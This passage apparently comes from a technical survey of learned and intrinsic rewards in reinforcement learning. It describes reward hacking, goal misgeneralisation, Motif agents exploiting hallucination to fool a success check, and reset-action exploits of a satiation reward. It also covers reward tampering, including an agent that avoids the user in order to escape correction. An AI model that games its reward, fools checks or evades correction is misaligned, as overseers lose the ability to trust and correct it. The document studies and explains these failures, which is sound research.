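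### Signs in the training logs

The logs should record visits to each object, both rewards, and the policy's entropy, because the return alone isn't enough to tell all of these failures apart.

| Failure | Extrinsic reward per episode | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| The swap comes earlier than in training | Falls suddenly | Entropy is still low at the fall and rises only afterwards |
| The swap comes late or never | Dips around the usual time of the swap | The learned reward turns negative although the favoured object is worth as much as before |
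| B improves and the agent stays away | Stays the same | The last visit to B was before the change |
| B improves, but the learned reward still penalises it | High on the rare visits to B | Extrinsic and learned reward have opposite signs at B, and visits don't become more frequent |
| The favoured object gets worse and the learned reward doesn't respond | Falls and stays low | The agent keeps visiting the same object |

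The third failure is the hardest to detect because the agent's return looks stable, like the scores of the beekeepers who went on earning 8 points per block. A count of episodes since the last visit to each object can indicate that the agent's knowledge may be out of date, but not whether anything has changed.

To tell whether a learned reward is holding an agent back after the environment's rewards change, the designer needs an independent estimate of what an agent could earn. Lee and colleagues report that people fell into fewer traps when they could regularly compare their earnings with the best possible earnings, although the rule never changed in that experiment. In a simulation, the designer can make a similar comparison by occasionally training a fresh agent on the extrinsic reward alone, with enough exploration to try every object. If the fresh agent earns 0.8 per episode while the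 established one earns 0.2, the designer knows that the learned reward is holding the established agent back.

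## When the learned reward and the extrinsic objective part

A learned reward can mislead an agent even if the environment doesn't change. But it can help only by differing from the extrinsic reward, so the designer needs a way to tell helpful differences from harmful ones.

### When a higher learned return means a lower extrinsic return

The two rewards should be compared by how they rank the agent's possible policies, not by how close their values are. In the Random ABC lifetime where A gives 0.2, B −0.5 and C 0.1, a learned reward of 2 for A, −5 for B and 1 for C is far from these values, but it leads an agent to A, the best object. A learned reward of 0.14, −0.5 and 0.15 is never off by more than 0.06, yet an agent that maximises it settles on C and gets 0.1 less in every episode than it would from A.

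Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) turn this into a definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Let J_ext(π) be the expected extrinsic return of a policy π, and J_learn(π) its expected return under the learned reward. The two rewards are hackable, over a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

$$J_{\text{learn}}(\pi') > J_{\text{learn}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{ext}}(\pi') < J_{\text{ext}}(\pi)$$

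The agent can change its policy in a way that raises its learned return and lowers its extrinsic return. In the example, switching from A to C does this.

Even very good learned rewards can rank two policies in the opposite order from the extrinsic objective. The best reward for the world of food and water gives a hungry agent −0.05 when it is thirsty and −0.01 when it isn't. An agent that stays by the water, never eats and is thirsty a tenth of the time gets −0.014 per step. An agent that is thirsty half the time but eats once every 200 steps gets about −0.027. The first agent has the higher learned return, although it never scores on the extrinsic objective. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies are considered, including those that choose actions at random, two rewards can avoid such reversals only if they rank all policies alike or one of them is constant.

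We can therefore use the definition to check whether a harmful change of policy exists, but not to predict whether training will lead to it. Singh's agents did well because learning from that reward led them to policies under which they ate often. A learned reward that is harmless with one learning algorithm can be harmful with another that searches more widely.

### A correct reward and the wrong goal

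A learned reward can differ from the extrinsic objective, and a trained policy can pursue something other than the learned reward. Because of this second mismatch, an agent can go wrong even after training on a correct reward. Experiments with hand-written rewards show this most clearly, because the reward in them is known to be correct.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and must avoid enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues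 call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to pursue a different goal from the one it was trained on.

The score alone can hide a split between the learned reward and the extrinsic objective. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the training, and its agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small lead may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since it ran into many coins on its way to the right.

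Langosco and colleagues also looked at the agent's critic, a second network that estimates the reward still to come and guides the policy's training. Its estimates were highest at the wall that ends each level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the wall permeable. A policy that pursued the critic's highest estimates would have stopped the agent at the wall, but the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases. In training, pursuing the rewarded coin, heading for the wall and moving right had all led to the same place.

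Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find it wherever it was placed.

Another of Langosco's tests resembles Key-Box. The agent got a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

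A learned reward that overvalued keys would cause the same hoarding, because the reward itself would differ from the extrinsic objective. Researchers can use the training logs to distinguish the two cases. If the learned reward is wrong, the agent's learned return stays high while its extrinsic return falls. If the policy has learned the wrong goal, both fall. Further training on the same reward can correct a policy that runs past the coin, but if the reward function overvalues keys, it only makes the agent better at collecting them.

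### Motif

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro et al., 2023) learned a reward from the preferences of a language model, Llama 2. The researchers used NetHack, a game in which the player explores a dungeon, collects items and fights monsters, with new levels in every game. The game displays a short message, such as "The door opens," on 10% to 20% of its screens. The researchers collected messages from games played by agents trained on the score and formed 500,000 pairs. They then had Llama 2 choose the better message in each pair, or neither.

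They then fitted a reward network r to these answers, using the formula

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}}$$

A message that scores 1 higher than another should thus win 73% of comparisons. During the agent's training, a message m earns

$$r_{\text{Motif}}(m) = \frac{r(m)}{N(m)^3}$$

if r(m) is at least as high as the median, and nothing otherwise. N(m) is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode, so a second appearance earns an eighth as much. Without this division, agents got into endless loops, trying to interact with armour and weapons that their set of actions didn't let them use. The cut-off at the median removes noise, but it also removes any penalty for the messages that the network rates lowest, some of which report the player kicking a pet. Motif's reward therefore encourages progress without teaching avoidance directly.

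No outer loop tested Motif's reward network against the game's score, though the default instructions to Llama 2 mentioned the score and ways to raise it. Even so, averaged over ten runs, agents trained on Motif's reward alone scored higher than agents trained on the score, and agents trained on both scored higher still. In two harder tasks, where the only task reward came from reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon, agents trained on the task reward never succeeded, with or without random network distillation, while Motif's agents made clear progress.

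The difference between the two rewards helped agents survive. Agents trained on the score hurried down the dungeon and met monsters they couldn't yet fight, while Motif's reward led agents to fight more, gain experience and live longer. It also made them less likely to kill the player's pet, which raises the score but which most players would avoid doing. Agents trained on the score killed the pet 99.4% of the time, compared with 33.4% for agents trained on Motif's reward alone, although the latter figure varied widely between runs.

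In the oracle task, the agent gets an extrinsic reward of 50 for finding the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. Agents trained with both this reward and the learned one succeeded about 30% of the time, while earlier methods without human demonstrations had made no meaningful progress. But when the researchers watched the games, they saw that the agents almost never left the first level. The agents survived there for thousands of turns until they met a yellow mold, killed it and ate it, which made them hallucinate and see monsters as other characters. They then stayed near a monster without attacking it until it happened to look like the oracle, and the program that checks for success counted this as finding the oracle.

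Agents trained on the task reward alone didn't discover the trick because they never lived long enough to exploit it. Adding Motif's reward gave agents the skills they needed. Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, in which two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour lead to unacceptable behaviour when combined. The fault was in the extrinsic reward, which didn't check whether the agent was hallucinating. The weights also strongly favoured the trick. The task reward of 50 had a weight of 10, while a message rated one standard deviation above average earned 0.1 on its first appearance.

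Checking a learned reward on its own isn't enough, even if the extrinsic reward has caused no trouble before. The designer has to train agents on both rewards together and watch what they do, because the success rate looked good even though the agents were cheating. Klissarov and colleagues then changed the task so that success didn't count during hallucination. Agents trained on both rewards still solved it, though less often. In another test, they kept the original task but reworded the instructions to Llama 2, with almost the same meaning. That change was enough to stop the cheating, and the agents went down the dungeon and found the real oracle.

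Later work has focused on removing the need for recorded games. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) has the language model rate messages while the agent plays, and reports strong results on NetHack tasks without a pre-collected dataset. This makes the method easier to apply, but the reward is harder to inspect before training because it changes as the agent learns.

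### Rewards that an agent can't farm

Motif's division by N³ limits how much an agent can earn by repeating itself. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, found a way to remove the profit from repetition completely. The designer picks a function Φ, called a potential, that gives each state a number, and adds to the extrinsic reward the term

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

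for each move from state s to state s′. Their theorem states that this addition never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved that no other form of added reward, computed from states and actions, offers this guarantee for every environment.

Suppose a designer wants to encourage an agent to pick up a key, which the agent can also drop. If each pick-up earns a bonus of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, picking up and dropping the key forever is worth 5.26. Now let Φ be 1 when the agent holds the key and 0 when it doesn't.

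| Action | Plain bonus | F | F discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the key | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Drop it | 0 | −1 | −0.9 |
| Pick it up again | 1 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| Drop it again | 0 | −1 | −0.729 |

Each cycle adds up to exactly zero. The same cancellation happens along any path, because every potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Over an episode of T steps, all that remains is

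$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the total is −Φ(s₀). This depends only on the starting state, so the agent's actions can't change it.

This safety limits how much the added reward can influence learning. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) points out that Q-learning with a potential-based term makes the same updates as Q-learning without the term but with different initial Q-values. For policy gradient methods, the paper proves that the term doesn't change the average update and can make individual updates noisier. This is because the term changes the return from any state s by −Φ(s), whichever action the agent takes there, so it can't make one action more attractive than another except through chance in a small sample.

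### Rewards with a memory

Ng's theorem assumes that Φ depends only on the current state. The reward networks of Zheng's group depend on the agent's whole history, and other learned rewards change while the agent trains. Suppose the potential for holding the key is 1 when the agent picks it up but 0.2 when the agent drops it. If the program uses the latest value, the agent receives 0.9 and then loses 0.2, so the discounted total for the cycle is 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.72. The agent can again gain reward by repeatedly picking up and dropping the key. To prevent this, the program must remember the earlier value of 1 and subtract that instead.

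Most learned rewards and curiosity bonuses aren't differences of potentials. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) converts them to that form. Its simplest method gives the agent the intrinsic reward as usual, then subtracts the discounted sum of those rewards on the last step of the episode. Generalised reward matching, from the same paper, can subtract each reward at some later step rather than at the end. Both methods leave the optimal policies unchanged, even for rewards that depend on history.

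The later a reward is taken back, the larger the deduction must be, because later amounts are discounted more. With a discount factor of 0.99, cancelling a reward of 1 from the first step takes a deduction of 152 after 500 steps, which is large enough to make learning unstable. After ten steps the deduction would be only 1.11, but the agent would keep the reward only briefly. *Minding Motivation* (Villalobos-Arias et al., 2025) compared three intrinsic rewards in MiniGrid with and without generalised reward matching. The intrinsic rewards changed how the agents played when used without matching, and matching reduced reward hacking in some tests but not all.

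### What protection costs in exploration

Random ABC shows what an agent can lose through such protection. The benefit of trying A comes in later episodes, but reaching A ends the current one. A program that cancels the learned reward at the end of each episode therefore adds the reward for reaching A and subtracts it on the same step, leaving the agent no incentive to go there. The protection does prevent the learned reward from changing which policy is best within an episode. But in the first episode, the best policy on average is to go to C, and the learned reward was useful because it favored a different choice.

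Applying the deduction at the end of the agent's lifetime would match the right objective, but by then the agent would have no episodes left.

A bonus that fades by itself doesn't have to be deducted. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* proves that bonuses based on information gain fall to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain about its environment's dynamics and rewards. This fading protects the agent's final policy rather than each step of its training, which seems the better trade-off when exploration matters and mistakes do little harm. The guarantee doesn't carry over to a learned reward network, which has no built-in tendency to fade.

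### Learning how far to trust an extra reward

Gupta and colleagues give up the guarantee and measure instead. Their method, BARFI, starts from an extra reward that a designer has written, which may be helpful or harmful, and trains the agent on

$$r = \phi_1(s,a) + \phi_2(s)\,r^{\text{extrinsic}} + \phi_3(s)\,r^{\text{extra}}$$

An outer loop adjusts all three functions to raise the extrinsic return. If the extra reward misleads the agent, the outer loop can lower φ₃ to zero or below. It also learns the agent's discount factor, with a small penalty for high values. This favours rewards that promptly indicate whether an action was good, since an agent with a low discount factor can learn only from those.

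Zheng's methods track the effect of a reward through one or a few policy updates. BARFI lets the agent learn until its policy stops changing, then calculates how that final policy would change if the reward changed. In the earlier example with two actions, suppose a penalty on large values of θ makes learning stop where ησ′(θ) = 0.1θ. Differentiating this equation at η = 0 shows that θ moves by 0.25/0.1 = 2.5 for each unit of η, compared with 0.25 after a single update. The calculation doesn't need a record of earlier updates, so its memory use doesn't grow with their number.

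Gupta and colleagues tested BARFI on Cart-Pole, where the maximum score is 500, and on MountainCar, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The agent received extra reward in Cart-Pole for copying either a good policy or a very poor one, and in MountainCar for either following a known good strategy or just going fast.

| Training reward | Cart-Pole, good advice | Cart-Pole, bad advice | MountainCar, good advice | MountainCar, reward for speed |
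|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Extrinsic plus extra | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Potential-based form | 9.0 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Adding the rewards together works slightly better than BARFI when the advice is good, but fails completely when the advice is bad. BARFI does well in all four columns, so it suits a designer who can't tell whether the advice is good.

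The last row is consistent with Ng's theorem, which covers potentials that depend only on the state. Here the researchers used an extra reward that also depends on the action as the potential. After the cancellation, the return from a step still contains −Φ(s, a), so the agent is penalised for taking the action the advice favours. In Cart-Pole, which has two actions, this reverses the advice and explains both the 9.0 and the perfect 500.

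In a small grid world, Gupta and colleagues gave a reward of 100 for reaching a corner and a bonus of 50 for each entry into the centre square. If an agent can re-enter the centre every two steps and its discount factor is 0.9, circling there forever is worth 263, while passing through once on the way to the corner is worth less than 150. BARFI learned a negative weight (φ₃) on the bonus at the centre, which turned it into a penalty.

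BARFI can correct bad advice only if its agents sometimes find the extrinsic reward. If the advice keeps them away from every source of that reward, all settings of φ₃ look equally poor. The method also begins with a warm-up period of training on the plain sum of the rewards, which would be dangerous where mistakes are irreversible.

In *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2022) keep the learned reward closer to the extrinsic one. They assign weights to events the program can count, such as eating an apple or poison, and adjust the weights until the policy updates from both rewards point in similar directions. They report faster learning than competing methods in five test domains. But requiring this agreement restricts exploration. If an agent in Random ABC has visited only C and found it good, its extrinsic update favours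 C, and a learned reward that must agree with that update can't send the agent to A.

### Learned shaping for language models

A preprint from July 2026 claims to combine learning across tasks with Ng's guarantee. Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, works with language models trained on a reward model, a network that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. The method, MeRLa, learns a second network Φ from 64 auxiliary tasks and adds its output for a prompt x and response y:

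$$\hat r(x,y) = r^{\text{base}}(x,y) + 0.3\,\Phi(x,y)$$

Chu reports that Llama-3-8B trained this way wins 90.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following test judged by another language model. It won 84.3% when trained with GRPO, the algorithm MeRLa builds on, without the added term. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 44.5% to 53.4%.

The paper also claims that the added term can't change which policy is best, but its proof doesn't support this. In the proof, Φ is a sum of potential differences over the words of the response. Without discounting, everything cancels except the potential of the finished response minus that of the prompt. Chu treats this remainder as independent of the policy, but it depends on the response, which the policy chooses. For example, if one response has a base reward of 1.0 and a Φ of 0, and another has a base reward of 0.9 and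 a Φ of 0.5, the added term makes the second response score higher than the first.

Ng's guarantee would require the same final potential for every finished response. The term would then add the same amount to every response to a prompt, and GRPO would cancel it out because it compares each response with others to the same prompt. The term can therefore help in this setting only by changing which response scores highest, which the theorem is supposed to rule out. That change is desirable when it corrects errors in the reward model, but the designer has no guarantee that the term won't introduce new ones.

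Other details also need checking. Chu describes an inner loop that trains language models on individual tasks, but the published algorithm only fits Φ to pairs of preferred and rejected responses and never measures how a model trained on Φ behaves. Chu says that removing one part of the method causes the largest drop, 3.7%, but then reports a 5.5% drop from removing another. Chu also gives the starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a score of 61.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0, while the benchmark's public leaderboard has listed it at about 23%. All the results come from one model and three runs, and until someone else reproduces them they are weak evidence that learned shaping improves language models.

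## Shortcuts that were absent when the reward was learned

Motif's agents could discover the trick with the yellow mold because hallucination was part of the game they trained in. A shortcut can also appear after the designer has chosen a reward, for example when a new version of the environment gives the agent an extra action. Chase Metoyer tested this in two preregistered studies, writing down the predictions and statistical tests before training the agents. The first study used a reward written by hand, and the second used one found by search.

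### A reward for relieving needs

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) used two tasks from MiniGrid, the set of small grid worlds in which Nguyen and Nguyen tested their adaptive bonus. In DoorKey, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. In KeyCorridor, it has to unlock a door and pick up a ball. A quick success earns a task reward of nearly 1 and a failure earns 0. The agents learned with PPO, the policy gradient algorithm used in many of the earlier experiments.

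The extra reward imitates hunger. The agent has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts every episode at 0.5 and grows a little at each step. A new view lowers the first need by 0.1. Picking up an object or opening a door empties the corresponding need. The drive D is the sum of the squares of the three needs, and the reward is the drop in the drive:

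$$r_t = D_t - D_{t+1}$$

An agent that picks up the key at the start lowers one need from 0.5 to 0 and earns 0.25, which Metoyer calls a satiation reward.

The total an agent can earn this way has a cap. As with Ng's potentials, the intermediate values cancel when we add up the rewards of an episode with T steps, so

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - D_T \le D_0 = 3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75$$

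With a discount factor γ below 1, the sum becomes

$$D_0 - \gamma^{T-1}D_T - \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\left(\gamma^{t-1}-\gamma^{t}\right)D_t$$

Neither subtracted term can be negative, so the cap is still 0.75. An agent can collect unlimited curiosity rewards from a noisy TV, but here it can't earn more than 0.75 in total by repeating any routine.

The formula is close to Ng's potential-based term with Φ = −D, but it omits the discount factor, and the potential isn't zero when the episode ends. The agent's actions can therefore change the total, up to the cap.

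### An action that empties the needs

MiniGrid agents have seven actions, one of which normally does nothing in these tasks. In some runs, Metoyer made this action reset all three needs to zero. Taking it on the first step earns the whole 0.75 at once.

Metoyer trained agents in four settings, in which the needs grew slowly or quickly and advantage normalisation was on or off. Advantage normalisation, a common option in PPO, puts the estimated benefits of the actions in each batch on the same scale. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes over the last tenth of its two million training steps. The table shows the number of DoorKey runs solved out of 20.

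| Growth per step | Normalisation | Without reset action | With reset action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | On | 20 | 1 |
| 1/160 | Off | 20 | 0 |
| 1/40 | On | 11 | 1 |
| 1/40 | Off | 20 | 0 |

The total was 71 of 80 runs without the action and 2 of 80 with it. In KeyCorridor, the counts were 20 of 20 without it and 0 of 20 with it.

An agent still got the most reward by solving the task. An agent that never reaches the goal gets no task reward, so its total can't exceed 0.75. An agent that presses the reset action first and then reaches the goal on step 17 gets 0.75 for the press and about 0.83, after discounting, for the goal. After subtracting a small amount for needs that have grown back, its total is close to 1.58.

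After the experiments, Metoyer checked 200 DoorKey layouts by computer at the two growth rates in the table. On every layout, an agent could get a return of at least 1.462 by pressing once or twice and then solving the task. The trained agents got about 0.7.

### A failure of learning

These agents ended up with less than half the available return, so their behaviour reflects a failure to learn rather than the best way to maximise the reward. Their policies stayed almost uniform, so they hadn't become skilled at pressing the reset action either. Median entropy was between 1.84 and 1.94 in the four settings, while choosing all seven actions equally often gives 1.946. At the slower growth rate, the agents pressed reset on 6% to 10% of steps, less often than if they had chosen at random.

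The agents may have learned so little from the extra reward because they had almost nothing more to learn about satisfying their needs. An agent that acts at random presses on one step in seven, so its first press comes early. After discounting, the agent earns about 0.71 on average, only 0.04 below the cap.

Pressing reset also removes the guidance that made the reward useful. Without the reset action, the agent earns at least 0.25 the first time it picks up the key. If it reset its needs to zero seven steps earlier and they grow by 1/160 per step, it earns 0.002 for the same pick-up.

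This doesn't fully explain the result, because agents with the reset action did worse than agents with no satiation reward. With normalisation on, 11 of 20 runs solved DoorKey on the task reward alone, compared with 1 of 20 with the satiation reward and the reset action at the slower growth rate. Metoyer suggests that the frequent small rewards for pressing outweigh the rare reward for reaching the goal when PPO rescales each batch. The experiments can't confirm this, because with normalisation off, PPO failed with or without the satiation reward.

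The training logs show that most agents never learned the task. Half of them had reached the goal by chance within about 27,000 steps, and only one of 80 never reached it. Of the 77 that reached it but ended in failure, only seven had partly learned the task before their success declined.

### A price on pressing

Metoyer then charged the agents for each press. The table covers DoorKey with slow growth and normalisation on.

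| Price per press | Runs solved | Steps spent pressing at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

A penalty of 0.1 per press was enough, although agents learned more slowly than they did without the reset action. In a smaller grid, where Metoyer could compute the best policy exactly, that policy stops pressing once the penalty exceeds 0.0114. The penalty also lowers the return of a random policy, which presses on one step in seven. It reduces the discounted return per episode by about 0.14 at a penalty of 0.01 and by about 1.43 at a penalty of 0.1. The second reduction is nearly twice the cap, so random pressing becomes clearly bad. Metoyer tested no penalty between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exact threshold in the larger grid is unknown.

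The remedy is cheap, but it requires the designer to know which action to charge for.

### Predictions that missed

Metoyer had predicted that only three of 20 runs would solve the task at a price of 0.1. The results did not support nine of the 23 hypotheses, including this one.

Several of the others involved what Metoyer calls farming, in which the agent repeatedly drops the key and picks it up again to relieve the same need. Agents farmed without any reset action. In DoorKey with normalisation on, no agent farmed when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 18 of 20 did at 1/30. Farming produced no net gain in reward, because the other two needs rose almost to their maximum while the agent handled the key. In one group of farming agents, the satiation reward totalled between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode.

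Metoyer expected that agents learned to farm before they found the goal, so he or she started some of them in the goal room early in training. Ten of 20 still farmed, compared with nine of 20 without this help. In KeyCorridor, Metoyer predicted that 12 of 20 agents would farm at the fastest growth rate, but none did.

Agents whose needs never refilled learned as fast as agents whose needs did, contrary to the prediction that refilling would speed up learning. When Metoyer kept only the need for new views, agents learned more slowly than with a standard bonus for views that are new in the episode. Most of the satiation reward's benefit had come from hand-written rewards for keys and doors.

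### Searching for a better set of needs

If an outer loop chose the needs instead, it might find a reward without this weakness. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer searched over rewards with four needs, one for each of four general events: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and toggling a door or box. Each need has a weight between −1 and 1, an amount of relief per event, and a refill rate that can be zero. These are the twelve numbers. The reward is again a drop in a drive, now

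$$V = \sum_{k} w_k h_k^2$$

where h is the level of a need and w its weight. A negative weight can turn an event into something to avoid.

Metoyer used two search methods, each with 120 candidates. CMA-ES draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution over the twelve numbers, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the candidates that scored best. The other method drew candidates at random. Metoyer used each candidate to train three agents on DoorKey and three on UnlockPickup, where the agent unlocks a door and picks up a box. Re-testing the best three candidates from each method brought the search stage to 1,560 training runs.

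The score was the area under the learning curve, which is the agent's recent success rate averaged over all of training. An agent that succeeds from the start scores nearly 1, and one that learns the task suddenly at the halfway point scores about 0.5.

### Scores on fresh seeds

For the re-test, each of the six finalists trained ten new agents per task, with new random seeds.

| Search method | Score in the search | Score on fresh seeds |
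|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.707 | 0.587 |
| CMA-ES | 0.692 | 0.596 |
| CMA-ES | 0.676 | 0.497 |
| Random search | 0.610 | 0.632 |
| Random search | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| Random search | 0.510 | 0.619 |

In the search, every CMA-ES finalist scored higher than every random-search finalist. On fresh seeds the order reversed.

We should expect a drop when someone picks the best of many noisy scores. If 120 candidates all had a true score of 0.5 and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, the best would appear to score about 0.76. But this doesn't explain why all three random-search finalists improved. The new seeds may have been easier or harder for particular rewards, but Metoyer did not test this. Either way, the winner's score in the search that selected it is poor evidence of how good it is.

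Metoyer had predicted that the CMA-ES winner would beat the random-search winner on both training tasks, but it did so on neither, probably because few of the twelve numbers matter much. Candidates did better with positive weights on picking up and toggling and with no refilling of either need. About one in 16 random candidates has all four of these settings, so 120 draws should contain seven or eight.

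### Transfer to one new task

The final test used 20 new agents for each reward and task. It included a larger version of KeyCorridor that was not used in the search. The table gives the mean area, with the number of solved runs in brackets.

| Reward added to the task reward | DoorKey | UnlockPickup | KeyCorridor (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES winner | 0.837 (20) | 0.349 (8) | 0.457 (4) |
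| Random-search winner | 0.867 (20) | 0.294 (3) | 0.298 (0) |
| Novelty within the episode | 0.603 (17) | 0.006 (0) | 0.064 (0) |
| None | 0.286 (8) | 0.003 (0) | 0.004 (0) |
| Satiation reward | 0.903 (20) | 0.073 (1) | 0.768 (20) |

The best reward from the CMA-ES search clearly beat the novelty bonus on the held-out task, which is good evidence that a searched reward can help on a task it wasn't trained on. The comparison isn't quite even, because the final test used a single weight for the novelty bonus, while the search used 720 runs to choose the twelve numbers in its reward.

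The hand-written satiation reward did even better. But on the KeyCorridor tasks it counts only picking up a key and opening the locked door, so its designer had already specified which events matter. On UnlockPickup, where it counts picking up any object and opening any door, it did much worse than the CMA-ES winner.

The winning CMA-ES reward function gives about 0.16 for the first pick-up in an episode, 0.24 for the first drop and 0.10 for the first toggle, and nothing for later ones. This may be why it fell behind in KeyCorridor, the held-out task, which has several closed doors. The agent may use up the toggle reward on a door that doesn't matter. Metoyer proposes this explanation but did not test it.

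### The reset action returns

Metoyer then retrained agents on DoorKey with the winning reward from the CMA-ES search and gave them a reset action that the search had never included. All four of the reward's weights were positive, so pressing reset at the start would earn 0.64, the most this reward can give in an episode. Because this number was positive, Metoyer predicted before running the test that learning would collapse.

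The mean area did fall, from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of solved runs fell from all 20 to four. DoorKey agents with no extra reward had a mean area of 0.286, so the searched reward had become worse than no extra reward, although this last comparison uses different seeds and Metoyer registered no test for it.

In exchange, the agents gained almost no intrinsic return, averaging 0.637 per episode with the reset action and 0.592 without it. At the end of training they pressed reset on 7.9% of steps, which is less often than a random policy would. The same was true of the agents with slowly growing needs in the first study.

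Both studies are preprints by the same author and use the same PPO settings in small grid worlds. The transfer result comes from one held-out task, and the second reset test used one reward and one task. Metoyer did not vary the small incentive for randomness in PPO's updates, which could matter a great deal when the failing policies are almost random. The reset action was always available, which is unlikely in most real systems. The studies show that a useful reward can fail in this way but provide little evidence of how often it would. The search stage cost about $22 in computing, so other researchers could easily repeat it with a different learning algorithm.

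### Why the search could not have helped

An outer loop compares reward functions only by how well agents perform in the training tasks. Two functions that give the same rewards throughout those tasks get the same expected score, even if they differ completely elsewhere.

Metoyer's set of candidates contains pairs of rewards whose differences have no effect in ordinary play but matter a lot if the agent can change the needs directly. For example, two rewards can both have a weight of 0.4 on picking up, 0.2 on toggling and none on new views, with no refilling, and differ only in their weight on dropping. In both, a single pick-up or toggle empties its need, but dropping has a relief of zero. The dropping need therefore stays at 0.5 whatever the agent drops, so its weight makes no difference in ordinary play.

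| Weight on dropping | First pick-up | First toggle | Emptying all needs at the start | Filling all needs at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.40 | −1.20 |
| −1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.30 |

Nothing in the search favours one row over the other. If the search had included the reset action, it could have favoured the second row, in which emptying the needs reduces the agent's reward. So adding a known exploit to the training tasks might well have worked here, though nobody has run that search.

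It would not have made the reward safe in general. In the second row, an action that fills every need earns 0.30, and a search that included only the reset action would not have detected this. No choice of the twelve numbers avoids the problem, because if a series of events earns a reward by lowering V, an agent that can set the needs to their final values earns the same total without the events.

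Selection can even favour rewards with this weakness. In Metoyer's search, candidates with a positive weight on toggling scored 0.351 on average, compared with 0.075 for those with a negative weight. But a positive weight also lets an agent gain reward by emptying that need. The search was therefore likely to end with a reward that an agent could exploit with the reset action, even though that action was absent during the search.

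### Tampering with what the reward reads

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways for an agent to interfere with its reward. The agent can change the reward function, including the feedback that trains it, or it can change the information that the function receives. Metoyer's reset action does the second, because it changes only the needs and leaves the formula the same.

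In one example, a reward function counts the diamonds that a camera shows in a goal area. The agent can get the reward without collecting any diamonds by covering part of the lens with pictures of them. Agents can also hack a reward without tampering with the camera or the reward function, by exploiting a mistake in the function.

One of their remedies is to base the reward on the full record of observations and actions instead of the latest observation. The record would include the agent's visit to the place where it can add fake diamonds. For the satiation reward, a program could recalculate the needs from the recorded pick-ups, door openings and views. The reset action would then change nothing, unless the agent could also alter the record. This protects against both emptying and filling the needs without the designer having to foresee either.

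Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable history-based reward exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task, because a designer could reward the agent for following that policy. This is little use to a designer who doesn't have such a policy, and a search might not find a suitable reward either. The lifetime reward network of Zheng's group receives the agent's history, so it could in principle learn to ignore fake relief. But if no training lifetime contains fake relief, nothing in the outer loop trains the network to tell it from real relief.

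The first kind of tampering matters when a reward is still changing while the agent learns. In another of the group's examples, the reward function wrongly rewards rocks until the agent walks past a user, who corrects it to reward diamonds. An agent that foresees the correction and judges the future by its current reward will avoid the user, while one that plans as if its current reward would last has no reason to do so and gets corrected. Ordinary training environments hide such problems. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out that the standard formulation of reinforcement learning assumes the agent cannot corrupt its feedback, and they built a test platform without that assumption.

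Everitt and colleagues ask when tampering would increase an agent's reward, and they leave intrinsic objectives for later work. Metoyer's first study shows that removing this benefit isn't always enough to prevent failure. In the smaller grid, with slow growth and no penalty for resetting, the best policy with the reset action earned only 0.012 more than the best policy without it, but PPO still failed when the action was available.

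### Adding known exploits to training

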